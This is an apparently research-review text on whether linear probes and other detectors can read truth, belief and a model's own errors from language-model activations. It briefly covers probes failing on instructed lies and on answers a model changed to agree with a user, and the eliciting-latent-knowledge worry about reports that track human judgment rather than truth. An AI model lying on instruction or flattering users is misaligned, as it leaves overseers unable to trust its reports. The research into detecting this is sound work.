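Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe, a small neural network, classified statements about cities, animals and other simple topics as true or false more accurately than the language model's own predictions did. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann repeated the experiment that year and found that the probe failed on the same statements with "not" added. A probe that gives a high score to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" is detecting something other than truth, perhaps only an association between Paris and France.

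Marks and Tegmark then tested whether probes transfer between very different statements. They trained probes on comparisons of numbers, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", and tested them on translations such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". Accuracy was above 95% in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. They also checked that the probes weren't just detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", a model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable.

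Garg has since compared these results with classifiers that see only the wording. One of them got 99% of the "larger than" comparisons right, presumably because a comparison that starts with a large number is usually true. A near-perfect probe score on that dataset is therefore no evidence that the model represents truth. The transfer to Spanish is much better evidence, because the wording classifier scored only 49% on the translations after training on the same comparisons, while the published probes scored 97%. Other transfers were poor. Probes trained only on affirmative city statements got 75% of the negated ones right in the 13-billion-parameter model and 37% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

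### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what an internal representation would have to be like to count as a belief. Economists can measure a person's beliefs by the bets the person accepts, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal marker that tags sentences as true or false, and they propose four standards for it:

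- Accuracy: the marker is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to be well informed.
- Coherence: it respects logical relations, so that a statement and its negation don't both count as true.
- Uniformity: the same marker works across different subjects and kinds of sentence.
- Use: the model relies on the marker when it works out what to write.

A representation can meet each standard to a different degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. The standards are also useful for assessing the newer experiments, because a probe can do very well on one standard and badly on another.

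### Accuracy on harder statements

Bao and colleagues found in 2025 that truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations of a statement, but less well to exam and trivia questions. Such questions differ from simple statements in subject, clarity and difficulty all at once. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi therefore varied the difficulty while keeping the subject fixed. They wrote six tasks about the locations of cities and three about arithmetic, with 1,000 to 2,000 statements each. They trained a separate linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 32 layers, using the activations at the last token.

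| Task | What the statement contains | Variation along the truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact: "The city of Paris is in France." | 17.0% |
| F1 | One fact with "not" | 13.6% |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% |
| F3 | A count over two cities | 3.3% |
| F4 | A count over five cities | 1.1% |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | 1.1% |
| A1 | One operation: "37 + 15 = 52." | 1.0% |
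| A2 | Two operations | 0.7% |
| A3 | Three operations | 0.5% |

Each percentage is the share of the variation in layer 25 activations that lies along that task's own truth direction. A direction with a small share can still separate true statements from false ones accurately, as A1 shows, but most of the variation at that layer is then unrelated to whether the statement is true.

Probes for F0 to F3 reached almost perfect AUROC in the early or middle layers. For F4, which has statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", the AUROC was about 0.82. It dropped as soon as the list grew from two cities to three. A model can probably avoid counting when there are only two, since "exactly 2" is true if both cities are in the country. For arithmetic, the truth direction appeared much later in the network. The probe for single operations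 had an AUROC of only about 0.65 at layer 12 but did well by layer 25. True and false equations with two or three operations still overlapped heavily at layer 25.

Gaps in the model's knowledge of geography can't explain the trouble with counting, because all the city tasks draw on the same facts. But Poulis and colleagues did not examine whether the model could answer the counting questions if asked. The model may not work out the count while it reads, in which case its activations don't encode whether the statement is true. Or they may encode it in a form that a linear probe at the last token misses. Harder statements were also longer, so length may have contributed. Whatever the cause, the result is discouraging for someone who wants to check a model's assertions, since many assertions worth checking, such as a total in a financial report, take several steps to verify.

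Statements whose truth is easy to read from activations can also become hard to read when their wording changes. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, took statements and questions from four existing datasets and added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They retrained the probe on each altered version, so a low score meant that true and false had become harder to separate in the activations, not just that an old probe no longer fit. They measured how unfamiliar the new wording was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to each successive token.

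On simple true-or-false statements, probes of Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but the score fell as the statements' perplexity rose. The same happened to some extent on the other datasets and in nearly all of the ten models. The score fell about as fast when Haller and colleagues kept only the exam questions the model had answered correctly in their original wording. It fell fastest for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. Translation also lowered the score, although the translated sentences had no higher perplexity than the English ones.

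Some of this decline may have causes outside the model. A typo in a drug's name can remove the information that identifies the drug, which would lower what Garg calls the ceiling along with the score. That explanation works less well for the translations, unless the translation software made many mistakes. A truth probe's accuracy figure therefore applies to statements worded roughly like the ones in its test.

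### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

Most probes can only classify a statement as true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tests what happens when a model has no information about a statement. Its datasets contain true and false statements about cities, medicines and words, along with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, probes trained only on true and false statements often classified the invented ones as true or false with high confidence. Asking the models directly had a different flaw, because they tended to favor one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for instance, answered "false" too often.

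The paper's own method trains three probes, one each for true, false and neither, and combines their scores into probabilities. It also uses every token of the sentence rather than only the last. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" can be true or false, and the method takes this into account in training. The resulting probe was more accurate than the two-way probes and transferred better between subjects.

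A verdict of "neither" would be useful for a sentence about an unknown city, but it is less useful for the Alder Bridge because the model has information that the bridge is nearly always open. Even an excellent three-way probe might therefore return "true" on the day of the cracked cable.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used the same 16 models to test how much the boundary between true and other statements moves when the training labels change. They added statements from well-known fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Then they retrained the three-way method's probe with either the fictional or the invented statements relabeled as true, and counted how many factually true statements it no longer classified as true.

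| Subject | Lost after relabeling invented statements | Lost after relabeling fictional statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Words | 32.7% | 4.1% |

Dies and colleagues call these losses retractions of belief and conclude that unfamiliar content destabilizes a model's beliefs more than familiar fiction does. But the model was the same in both measurements, and only the probe's labels changed. The number of relabeled statements also differed, with fewer fictional statements than invented ones in every subject. The word dataset had 3,500 invented statements and about 2,500 true ones, so after the relabeling most of the probe's examples of "true" were invented.

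A second experiment avoids both problems because it doesn't use a probe. The model read 100 invented or fictional statements in its prompt, then judged whether a true statement was correct. For cities, it stopped answering "true" for 36.3% of the statements after reading invented material and 26.1% after fiction. For the other two subjects, the gap was about three percentage points. The baseline prompt had no added text, so some of the effect may come from the length of the addition. The familiarity effect probably exists, but it looks much smaller here than in the 32.7% figure.

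### Coherence: negation and context

Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2024 for why probes fail on negated statements. They described the activations for a set of statements with two directions instead of one:

h ≈ average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for one with "not". The direction t_G separates true from false whatever the wording. The direction t_P depends on the product τ·p, which is 1 for both "Paris is in France" (true, affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false, negated). For sentences about cities, t_P therefore encodes whether the city is in the named country.

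If a probe's training statements are all affirmative, then p is always 1 and the two directions can't be told apart. The difference between the average true and the average false statement is 2(t_G + t_P), and a simple probe will point along it. For negated statements the corresponding difference is 2(t_G − t_P). If the two directions are perpendicular, the sign of the gap between the probe's scores for true and false negated statements is the sign of

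(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

When t_P is the longer of the two, the probe gets negated statements backwards.

Poulis and colleagues observed this reversal. From layer 4 on, their probe for F0 was nearly perfect on affirmative statements about cities. On the negated ones, its AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, so it ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G was ahead. By then, the same probe sorted negated statements well. Bürger and colleagues had analyzed layer 12, so their two directions seem to describe a stage of the model's processing rather than a lasting feature of how it represents truth.

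A researcher who probed only layer 7 with affirmative sentences would see an almost perfect score, but the same probe might reject "The Alder Bridge is not in Australia" because the bridge and the country don't match. Haller and colleagues add that negation barely hurt the probe's performance when they trained a new one on negated statements. The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found thus came from what the probe had learned, not from missing information in the activations.

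*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* finds that the signals for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites, as they would be if a model had a firm opinion on every statement. The true and false directions found by its best probe have an effective rank of 1.93, where a single axis would give 1 and two fully independent dimensions would give 2. This can be coherent, because a model with no information about the city of Staakess should give little support both to the statement that it is in Marbate and to the negation of that statement.

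Coherence also requires that a belief change when relevant information arrives, and only then. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pairs of sentences. One prompt includes the picture description "Four children are playing in some water" and marks it as correct. A probe then scores the claim that the children are wet. Suppose the claim scores 0.55 alone and 0.90 after the description, an effect of 0.35. If an unrelated sentence instead moved the score from 0.55 to 0.69, the error would be 0.14 / 0.35, or 40% of the legitimate effect.

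Schouten and colleagues tested probes on Llama 2 and OLMo models. The probes generally responded to context, but irrelevant sentences often changed their scores too. The kind of error varied with the layer, the model and the data.

The coherent response isn't always obvious. If the prompt labels a description incorrect, a model could accept the label and lower its confidence in whatever the description supports. It could also ignore the label and rely on its own view of the description. Schouten and colleagues measure departures from each policy separately, since no probe could satisfy both. The same choice arises when a user writes that the Alder Bridge closed this morning. A probe score could reflect either the user's statement or what the model learned in training, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

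### Does one direction work everywhere?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B. The statements were true or false by definition, as empirical facts, by logic, within a work of fiction, or according to common moral judgment. Probes trained on any one kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of that kind and transferred well to the other four. This is strong evidence that the model represents the five kinds similarly, since "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" and "A triangle has three sides" have little in common except that people count both as true.

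Frodo is fictional, so a sentence saying he carried a ring is not literally true. A probe that scores it as high as a sentence about the boiling point of water is detecting something like "correct in its setting". This makes the probe a little awkward as a truth detector, because a user has to know which setting applies.

The pattern no longer held when Ying and colleagues put simple true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted the true statements as lies because these disobeyed the instruction. A probe that detected truth regardless of the instruction would therefore rank the statements backwards and score near 0, while a probe for honesty toward the user would score near 1. The probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55, so they reliably detected neither. They did about as badly on answers that a model had changed to agree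 with a user.

However, a single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as a probe trained specifically for it. This model therefore has a general truth direction, even though training on any one dataset doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues removed the general directions from the activations and still found others that worked for one dataset and were close to useless on the rest. A probe trained on a single kind of statement probably picks up a mixture of general and dataset-specific directions.

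The usual measure of how similar two probes are is the cosine of the angle between them, and this turned out to be a poor guide to transfer. The activations have 8,192 dimensions, but most of their variation lies in fewer than 100, and differences between probes along the remaining dimensions hardly affect any score. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

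similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

This version explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets. The ordinary cosine explained 56%.

In the experiments by Poulis and colleagues, how well a probe transferred to other statements depended on difficulty. A probe trained on two-city counts had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city counts, although a probe trained on five-city counts reached 0.82. Probes sometimes transferred well from harder to easier statements. One trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" separated true from false simple statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25. This suggests that the model has a common marker for "correct" that covers both arithmetic and geography, at least when the statements are easy to judge.

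They also found that instructions affect the truth directions. In some runs they put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the directions found with this instruction were almost perpendicular to those found without it, as measured by ordinary cosine similarity. That figure may exaggerate the change, given what Ying and colleagues found about the measure. But probes trained without the instruction also lost accuracy on activations recorded with it, sharply at certain layers for simple facts and consistently for counting. With the instruction, the probe trained on one-step sums separated true from false city statements perfectly.

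Different ways of asking for a verdict produced similar directions. Leaving out "Answer:" brought the direction back close to the original, so the question alone did not cause the shift. Extra words alone did not explain it either, because the meaningless prefix "Green table running bright", also with "Answer:" at the end, shifted the direction less than a request for a verdict did. Perhaps a model computes a verdict when it is about to answer "yes" or "no", but not when it only reads a statement. If so, a probe trained on statements without instructions could be unreliable in conversations, where instructions are common.

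### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by altering the activations, as in the Othello experiments. Marks and Tegmark had a model label statements as TRUE or FALSE and changed its activations along a probe's direction while it processed a false statement. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model became as confident in TRUE as it was for true statements. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones. If the change raises the average for false statements to 0.45, the effect is (0.45 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.85.

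In the 13-billion-parameter model, one direction was computed by subtracting average activations for affirmative and negated statements about cities, then tested on statements about Spanish translations. Pushing false statements toward TRUE along this direction had an effect of 0.85, and pushing true statements toward FALSE had an effect of 0.97. The direction from a standard trained probe, using the same data, had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the translation statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction it finds.

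Another control weakens the result somewhat. A direction that separates likely from unlikely text also had an effect of 0.70 on false statements, even though it is bad at sorting true from false. In the Spanish dataset, true statements are nearly always more likely than false ones, so the model may be partly using likelihood there.

Other experiments tested the model's choice of words instead of its TRUE and FALSE labels. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* reports how much more an intervention affects the correct completion of a sentence than a random word of the same length. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations for its three-way probe and 0.16 for a direction computed from averages. Bürger and colleagues' method reached 0.41 but transferred badly between datasets. Schouten and colleagues moved the representation of a premise along a truth direction, and the conclusion's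 score moved too, which suggests that the model uses the direction to draw inferences.

Ying and colleagues found that a general direction can separate true from false statements of every kind well without helping the model choose correct answers. They intervened on a smaller Llama model as it processed answers to 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in the odds of the correct answer over an incorrect one. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised these odds by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Even the specific directions mostly strengthened correct answers that the model already rated as more likely, and did little when it rated the incorrect answer higher. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is only a blend of specific ones. If so, it could be a good monitor without being something the model uses.

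Some models have representations that come reasonably close to belief by all four standards for simple facts in familiar wording. The case is much weaker for counts, long calculations and statements that follow unusual instructions.

### Where the labels come from

Even a perfect reading of a system's beliefs would be evidence of truth only to the extent that those beliefs are true. In these experiments, the link to truth comes from the labels. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* takes its labels from a geographical database, a database of medicines and a dictionary. An entry in the medicines database rests on trials in which doctors gave the drug to patients and recorded what happened. Poulis and colleagues calculated the answers to their equations. For four of their five kinds of truth, Ying and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write pairs of true and false statements,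 then removed the doubtful ones by hand.

A probe reads only activations when it scores a new statement, but its weights depend on the earlier checks that produced its training labels. If we retrain it on the same activations with every label reversed, we get −w instead of w, and a statement that used to score 0.92 now scores 0.08, even though the model hasn't changed. As with contrast-consistent search, someone who has checked at least a few statements has to say which end of the scale means "true".

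Turning a score into a probability also requires checked statements, because a score of 0.9 doesn't by itself mean that 90% of such statements are true. The *Trilemma* paper addresses this with conformal prediction, which uses a separate batch of labeled statements to choose how many verdicts to return. It might return "true" alone or "true or neither", and the set includes the right verdict at least, say, 90% of the time. This guarantee holds for new statements that resemble the labeled ones, but it wouldn't carry over to a different subject or to facts that have changed since the labeling.

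Using truth as the label makes a model's beliefs harder to measure. According to the *Trilemma* paper, we know that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false because we can look at a map, but the model may never have come across Bissau. Suppose a model represents 900 of 1,000 statements correctly and is mistaken about the other 100. A probe that reported its beliefs perfectly would agree with the labels only 90% of the time, and training would count its accurate reports of the 100 mistaken beliefs as errors. Researchers reduce the problem by choosing statements that the model almost certainly knows, which is also one reason their accuracy figures are so high.

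### True, or what people would judge true

The labels record what people judged to be true. This usually makes no difference, but it can when a sentence is disputed. Most governments would call "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" true, but Russia has controlled the city since 2014 and claims it as its own, so a labeler in Moscow might mark the sentence false.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has represented internally even when people can't check it. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The system's internal states might still represent the theft. To detect this, we could train a second program to answer questions from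 those states, using cases in which people are confident of the answer. A program that reports what the states represent about the diamond would fit these cases, but a very different program that works out what a person looking at the camera would say would fit them equally well.

A probe trained on human labels may detect what the labelers judge true instead of what is true. A probe for truth and a probe for human judgment give the same answers wherever the labelers are right, so those statements can't show which one training has found. Adding statements that the labelers get wrong makes the problem worse, because the labels match human judgment by definition. If people mislabel 20 statements in 1,000, a perfect probe for truth agrees with 98% of the labels, and a perfect probe for human judgment agrees with all of them. Training that only rewards agreement with the labels will favor the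 probe for human judgment.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a model trained on people's text benefits from representing what those people believe, so a probe could realistically be detecting human judgment rather than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann had already raised the same worry about commonly held beliefs in 2023.

Better-informed labelers can solve part of the problem. One of the datasets Haller and colleagues used, TruthfulQA, consists of questions about which many people hold false beliefs, and its labels follow expert judgment instead. Probes trained on its original wording scored well above chance, so the activations contain some information that separates correct answers from popular mistakes. But these probes may track what experts judge true rather than what is true, and the two differ wherever the experts are mistaken.

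To tell a probe for truth from a probe for human judgment, a researcher would need a statement that the labelers got wrong and someone else later checked. For example, the labelers might think the Alder Bridge is open because their webcam has frozen on an image of moving traffic. If the model has also read the inspector's report that the bridge is closed, a truth probe might score "the bridge is open" low, while a probe for human judgment would score it high. The researcher could then find out which probe they have by visiting the bridge. This test is impossible for statements that nobody can check, which are the ones for which people would most like to have a truth probe.

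## Experiments that try to detect a model's own false answers

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) study how to detect a model's own wrong answers from its internal states. They ask a model a question such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", let it answer freely, and label the answer correct or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, "Hartford". A detector then has to predict the label using only the numbers the model computed while reading the question and writing the answer.

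The false answers a model gives are mostly ones to which it assigned a high probability. They should therefore be harder to tell from true answers than falsehoods such as "Baghdad is in China", which few models would give as an answer.

Some methods called hallucination detection judge statements supplied to the model rather than the model's own answers. In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) have a Llama model assess a given statement step by step, then train a probe on the activations from that assessment. They use the model's confidence in its verdicts as training labels, so the probe learns what the model is confident about. The probe's accuracy was 90% on a collection of mostly simple factual statements, but 71% and 68% on two collections of text written by language models.

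### Reading the answer

Earlier detectors often used the activations at the last token a model wrote. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", that token comes well after the answer, "Hartford". Orgad and colleagues therefore had a language model extract the exact answer, and they trained a linear probe on the activations at the answer's last token.

For Mistral-7b-instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia questions and from 0.74 to 0.92 on math questions. A simpler detector, which uses only the model's score for the lowest-scoring token in its answer, reached 0.75 on trivia and 0.71 on math.

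The probes did not transfer well between datasets. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most scores were above 0.5, partly because a detector that ranked everything backwards also counted as a success. But the scores were rarely higher than those of the simpler detector, so on new datasets the probes may have detected only the uncertainty already visible in the output.

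### Reading only the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tried to predict errors before the model had written anything. They ran six open models on trivia questions and saved the activations, h, at the last token of each question. Then they let the models answer and averaged the activations separately for questions the model got right (μ₁) and wrong (μ₀). The score for a new question is

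w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − ½(μ₁ + μ₀))·w / |w|

A positive score means that the activations are closer to the average for questions the model got right.

On new trivia questions, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83, depending on the model. The same direction also predicted errors about which country a city is in (0.73 to 0.88) and about the birth years of notable people (0.68 to 0.83). On multi-step math word problems, it did little better than guessing.

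For five of the six models, a classifier that saw only the wording of the question did slightly better on trivia than one that used the model's activations. Some questions are hard, and a classifier can detect this from their wording. But the wording classifier did worse on cities and birth years, so the activations do contain information about what a particular model can answer.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that this information is a kind of confidence. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" had the lowest scores. The highest-scoring questions for one Mistral model included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which it got right, and of the writer A. A. Milne, which it put ten years too late. Milne is famous, so a score that mainly reflected familiarity would be high even if the model gave the wrong year.

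A score computed from the question alone also can't be used to tell a true answer from a false one to the same question. If a model replies "Hartford" on one run and "New Haven" on the next, both answers get the same score.

### Semantic entropy

A model that doesn't know an answer often gives a different one each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure of uncertainty:

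1. Ask the model the same question several times (they used ten), choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities so that the answers can vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model decides.
3. Let p(c) be the share of answers in group c, and compute the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

(This is the simpler of two versions. The other also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, and performs about equally well.)

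Suppose a model answers the question "When did the Alder Bridge open?" five times, with "1932", "It opened in 1932", "In 1932", "1934" and "The bridge opened in 1928". The first three mean the same, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95.

Treating every wording as a different answer would give an entropy of ln 5, or about 1.61, the maximum for five answers. If all five answers were "1934", the entropy would be zero, even if the bridge had opened in 1932.

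Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect errors they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. They say the measure doesn't help with consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for spotting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for a probe trained on activations and correctness labels.

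Semantic entropy needs only the model's output, but generating ten extra answers takes a lot of computation. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, therefore trained linear probes that use the activations for a single answer to predict whether the entropy would be high or low. The training labels come from sampling the model's own answers, so nobody has to know the correct ones.

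These probes predicted whether a model's semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted entropy also fell, even though its training questions had no passages. The entropy probes detected errors on unfamiliar datasets better than probes trained on correctness, by 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC.

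Kossen and colleagues suggest that the entropy of a model's answers is easier to read from its internal states than their correctness, because entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness labels depend on outside information. The cracked cable could make the model's answers about the Alder Bridge false, but it would not change how much those answers vary.

### Errors that look like recall

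Signals of uncertainty and unfamiliarity should reveal when a model is guessing. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors also catch errors that come from something the model has learned.

Barack Obama's name illustrates the problem because it often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model that has learned this association may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. The same association can produce true statements, such as that Obama taught in Chicago. (The original example has "studied", which is wrong because he studied elsewhere.) In both cases, the model forms a detailed representation of Obama, passes it to the end of the sentence and retrieves a city strongly linked to him. If asked where an obscure person called Brenda Johnston was born, the model has little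 to retrieve but may still answer "Portland".

For the experiment itself, Cheang and colleagues wrote 12,293 queries about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, using facts from the database Wikidata. They gave them to two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and sorted the wrong answers with an intervention:

1. Run the query normally and record the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.
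2. Run it again while blocking attention to the tokens of the person's name, so that information about the person can't reach the point where the model answers.
3. Measure how much the probabilities change, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if they stay the same.
4. Call the error *associated* if the change is larger than the average change for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise.

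LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. Mistral's numbers were similar. Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate correct answers from one type of error at a time, with 2,000 examples for training and 400 for testing. The AUROC scores for LLaMA were:

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
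| Activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

For Mistral, the activations at the last token scored 0.92 and 0.63. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed in meaning scored about 0.84 and 0.62 for both models.

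A person's page views detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, even though they involve no access to the model. When the probes detect these errors, they may therefore be largely picking up how well known the person is. Among the people with the fewest page views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated errors. Among those with the most, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Associated errors, which detectors struggle with, thus made up nearly three in ten of the errors about the most-viewed people.

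Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the models to refuse instead of answering wrongly. They trained LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. It then refused 82% of new queries that had led to unassociated errors. It refused 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so the training didn't teach it to tell associated errors from correct answers. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new queries of that type.

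Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They defined associated errors as those that depend on the person's name at least as much as a typical correct answer does, so a detector that relies on attention to the name was bound to have trouble distinguishing them from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, and point out that altering other parts of the computation also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways. Both models are small, and the queries covered only four kinds of fact.

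The signals are still useful. If a detector caught all of LLaMA's unassociated errors and let every other answer through, 3,506 of the remaining 4,912 answers (71%) would be correct, compared with 29% without a detector. The other 1,406 would be false.

An AUROC of 0.69 also means that the activations contain some information about associated errors, and an experiment by Orgad and colleagues suggests a better way to use it. They sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one with the highest probe score. This greatly improved accuracy even on some trivia questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, as long as the right answer appeared at least once. For some types of error, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. Comparing answers to the same question removes the influence of how familiar the question is, which may be why it works better than judging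 one answer alone.

But consistent errors were hard to identify as consistent. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes to identify the type of error, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers and 0.59 to 0.67 for questions that repeatedly drew the same wrong answer.

### Do newer tests include confident errors?

Some recent detectors have higher scores, but an overall AUROC can hide a weakness. It is an average over all the errors in a test. If 16% of the errors are associated, as LLaMA's were, and a detector scores 0.69 on those and 0.93 on the rest, its overall AUROC is

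0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 ≈ 0.89.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports a score of 0.952 for a simple linear probe on models with about 7 billion parameters. If the probe scored only 0.69 on associated errors, those errors could make up at most about 15% of the test, even if it scored perfectly on the rest. So either the probe detects associated errors much better than the detectors Cheang and colleagues tried, or the test contains few of them. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to a controlled set-up with paired examples, which may not have the same mix of errors as ordinary use.

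How a test is built can also favor one kind of detector. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes beat methods based on sampled answers by at least 0.367 AUROC for every combination of model and dataset. But none of those sampling methods scored above 0.55, whereas semantic entropy, which is also a sampling method, averaged 0.79 in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. One possible reason is that if a test supplies the answers to be judged, variation among the model's own answers won't indicate much about whether the supplied ones are true.

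*PARALLAX* (2026) examines how far such features of benchmarks explain detectors' scores. Most of the internal-state detectors it tested, including the semantic entropy probes, scored close to chance. Two, including Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe, were consistently better than chance, with an average AUROC of about 0.88 on one benchmark. Even a high score doesn't show that activations are needed, because the output might contain the same information. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) therefore argues for comparing probes with a combination of several output signals.

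Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported strong results from only 50 labeled questions. For each question, they subtracted the model's average activations for the wrong answers from its activations for the right one. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then scored new answers by how far they lay along it. Subtracting the activations for the question without an answer instead gave a steadier direction, but one that mainly reflected the presence of an answer. On four-option science questions with Gemma-2-2B, this direction identified the right answer 28% of the time, against 67% for the direction based on wrong answers.

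The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Choosing the answer to which Llama-3.1-8B assigned the highest probability was right 29% of the time, while choosing by the direction was right 80% of the time. The wrong options in this test resemble associated errors, since many people have written these misconceptions down. This result is the best evidence here that activations can be used to distinguish such errors from the truth.

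However, people wrote the options, so the direction was tested on supplied answers rather than the model's own. Armstrong and colleagues say it separates calibrated answers from overconfident ones, and a direction that responded only to cautious wording might also do well. Comparing it with a classifier given only the words, as Garg recommends, would help show whether wording explains the result. The direction also had to be learned from TruthfulQA questions that someone had already labeled. A direction learned from science questions improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 percentage points in the three smaller models.

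On single answers from a small Qwen model, again to a multiple-choice exam, the direction detected errors with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answer's probability. Armstrong and colleagues also had a model write five answers of its own to each trivia question and used the direction to choose among them. The chosen answers were right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's ordinary answer and 46.7% if a right answer had been chosen whenever there was one. They attribute this result to the difference in format between short exam answers and free text, and propose finding the direction from examples in the same format as the answers being judged. The method has not yet been shown to detect a model's own errors in free text.

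Confident errors are likely to make up a growing share of models' false answers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that as models more often admit that they don't know, the errors that remain are mostly confident ones, which are the hardest to detect from uncertainty in the output.

### Familiarity, recall and uncertainty

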